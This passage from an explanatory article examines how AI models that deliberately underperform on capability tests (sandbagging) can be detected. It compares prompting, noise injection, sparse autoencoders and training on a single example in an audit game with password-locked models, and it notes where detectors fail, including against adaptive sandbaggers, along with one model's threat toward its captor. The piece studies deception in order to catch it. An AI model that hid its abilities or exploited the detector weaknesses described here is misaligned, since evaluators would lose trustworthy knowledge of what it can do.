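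After the game, the researchers also tried *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can roughly label. In the two sandbaggers, some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the honest model that the red team had built both sandbaggers from, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests. An auditor who saw only that feature would have had another false alarm, because the model hadn't refused anything.

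### Prompting

The auditors also compared each model's normal scores with its scores under 16 additional instructions. These included encouragement, a fake administrator's override, a psalm and orders to do badly. Encouragement might help any model, but the auditors reasoned that if a psalm raised a score, something may have been holding it down.

The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on this method, and it misled them badly. Irrelevant prompts often helped harmless models as much as they helped sandbaggers. Cedar improved less than Yew. The researchers later compared the gains on tests where a model was sandbagging with the gains elsewhere and found no significant difference.

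The auditors had to judge 21 combinations of model and test. With 16 prompts for each, there were 336 comparisons. Even if no prompt had any effect, about 17 of these would show a gain significant at the 5% level by chance. This makes real gains hard to identify, though the auditors did find a real gain of 8 points for Oak on the security puzzles.

The auditors' most dramatic result was a false alarm. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% after they showed it the transcript of a successful game, and they took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the transcript. The transcript also showed Maple how to enter its moves correctly.

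### Adding noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding small random numbers to a model's parameters. This should make an honest model worse. A sandbagging model may get better, if the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform before it does much damage to the skill itself. They measure the effect with an improvement ratio:

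improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The ratio's numerator comes from the best of about 500 noisy versions of the model, so an honest model will often have a ratio slightly above 1 by luck. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio on school science questions was 1.03 normally and 1.97 when the model was told to underperform. Across all models and tests, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't trained on. If it misclassified honest and sandbagging models at the same rate, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 25.

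Most of these models were told to get answers wrong. Mistral Large was told only that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. It got two-thirds of 30 maths questions right, while two of its noisy versions got all 30. A model with a two-thirds chance on each question would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation even across hundreds of noisy versions.

Noise worked much less well on Cedar and Oak when the researchers tried it after the game. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't, with standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. If each set of ratios follows a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagging cases and 36% of the others, a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

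The difference may be partly due to how the models came to underperform, since the audit's researchers also saw ratios of about 2 when they simply told a model to do badly. But that can't fully explain it, because Tice and colleagues also tested two password-locked models and got ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. Noise also raised Cedar's score somewhat when the model had the password and wasn't sandbagging, perhaps because its usual answers weren't its best.

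### Training on one correct answer

Further training was the most effective detection method in the game. For each test, the auditors trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, then compared the suspect's scores before and after.

One worked example contains far too little information to teach a model graduate-level science, but a small adjustment may be enough to make a model use knowledge it already has and habitually withholds. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

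The researchers have good evidence that the locked models already had the skill. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers ended up better than that model. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers often recovered most of the hidden ability.

In the audit game, training raised the auditors' credence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time before they could train Oak on the security puzzles or train Yew at all. The researchers ran this training afterwards and concluded that, with its results, the auditors would probably have identified Oak as a sandbagger and Yew as honest. Baobab would still have been hard to classify, because it gained 10 points on the science questions after training, and the small honest model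 gained as much on some of the reasoning problems.

No cut-off on the size of the gain would have solved this. Cedar was hiding about 8 points on the science questions, which is less than Baobab, an honest model, gained. An honest model can improve because its ordinary score may not be its best. It may have misread the required format or reasoned too briefly, and a good example can correct that. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which exaggerates every gain a little.

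The size of a sandbagger's gain from training can also mislead. Oak improved by about 35 points on the security puzzles after training, but the password raised its score by only 13, so more than half of the gain was beyond what the password restored. Some of that was probably skill that the red team's training had damaged, since the original model had scored 15 points higher than Oak did with the password.

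The auditors hoped that a sandbagger trained on one test would also improve on others, but an honest model wouldn't. After training on a science example, Cedar gained 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 at tic-tac-toe. But the small honest model also gained 10 points on some reasoning problems from a coding example, as much as it did from a reasoning example. Oak gained nothing on the puzzles from training on other tests, presumably because it wasn't holding back on those tests. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed hidden abilities in earlier studies, didn't help with either sandbagger.

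### How the methods compare with those for games

Some of the audit methods have close counterparts in golf, sumo and chess, and others have almost none.

| Method | Nearest counterpart in games | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores and errors | Golf's odds tables and Regan's model of move quality | Millions of golf rounds show how people at each level score, but the auditors had one small honest model |
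| Reading activations | A message arranging a loss | The message states a plan in words, while a probe score needs interpreting |
| Prompting | Comparing bouts that matter with bouts that don't | A prompt can also help with the task itself |
| Adding noise | None | An organiser can't disrupt a player's motive while leaving her skill intact |
| Training on a correct answer | Coaching a player and seeing how fast she improves | A player takes the lesson with her, while a tester can train a copy and leave the original as it was |

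Testers can copy, rerun and retrain a model, which lets them rule out several innocent explanations for poor performance that sports officials have to consider. Each run starts from the same state, so fatigue or frustration from an earlier test can't explain a poor result. Testers can also repeat a test until luck hardly matters. But a model that isn't sandbagging may still have abilities that don't show under ordinary prompts, and testers have to account for this.

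But a new model has no long record of sincere play. Economists could compare a wrestler's bout on the bubble with his other bouts against the same man, and golf committees can look up what a player shot two years ago. A new model's record may consist entirely of tests, and it may have held back in all of them. Haroen and colleagues note that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because testers have to measure it against an ability they may not know.

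The audit gives some idea of how useful a track record would be. Prompting didn't separate sandbaggers from harmless models, but it generally improved the sandbaggers' performance more than that of the honest models they came from. Someone with access to both versions could have used that difference as evidence of sandbagging, but an outside auditor will rarely have an earlier version that is equally capable and known to be honest. Everyday use might partly make up for this, since a model that writes good software for customers but fails coding tests would stand out. It would help less with dangerous skills, which customers should rarely ask a model to use.

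Like golf's automatic handicap reductions and chess's rating floors, training on correct answers corrects a number without anyone having to decide why it was wrong. If a tester only wants to know what a model can do, it doesn't matter much that Baobab improved honestly. But training requires correct answers, while a handicap committee needs only old scorecards. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write those answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may become unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people providing the examples.

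### Trained stand-ins

Cedar and Oak underperformed because the red team had trained them to, and a model that sandbags unprompted may be quite different. It might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this. Cedar and Oak had no need to reason about it. Probes might also work better on a model that represents itself as deceiving someone, whereas the trained models may have learned to underperform only as a reflex.

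A model with its own reasons for scoring low might also be harder to correct. Training on a single example undid the password-locking, but such a model could resist further training. Tice and colleagues also point to evidence that this sort of training changes a model only slightly, which might be enough to undo a lock that researchers added recently but not a tendency that developed during the model's original training. The success of training in the audit is therefore weaker evidence about real sandbaggers than about password-locked models.

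The audit was also small, with ten models (including those in the practice round), one team of auditors, and tests with clear right answers. The red team built every sandbagger from the same Llama model. Because of these limits, the researchers give no detection rates. They tried noise and sparse autoencoders only after learning which models were sandbagging, so an auditor without that knowledge might do worse with these methods.

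Even the labels are somewhat uncertain. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, Maple played a melodramatic character who threatened to hunt down his captor. The red team hadn't known about this, and the researchers concede that Maple perhaps shouldn't count as harmless.

The five models also stayed fixed during the audit. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that catches a fixed sandbagging model may miss one that adapts to the detector.
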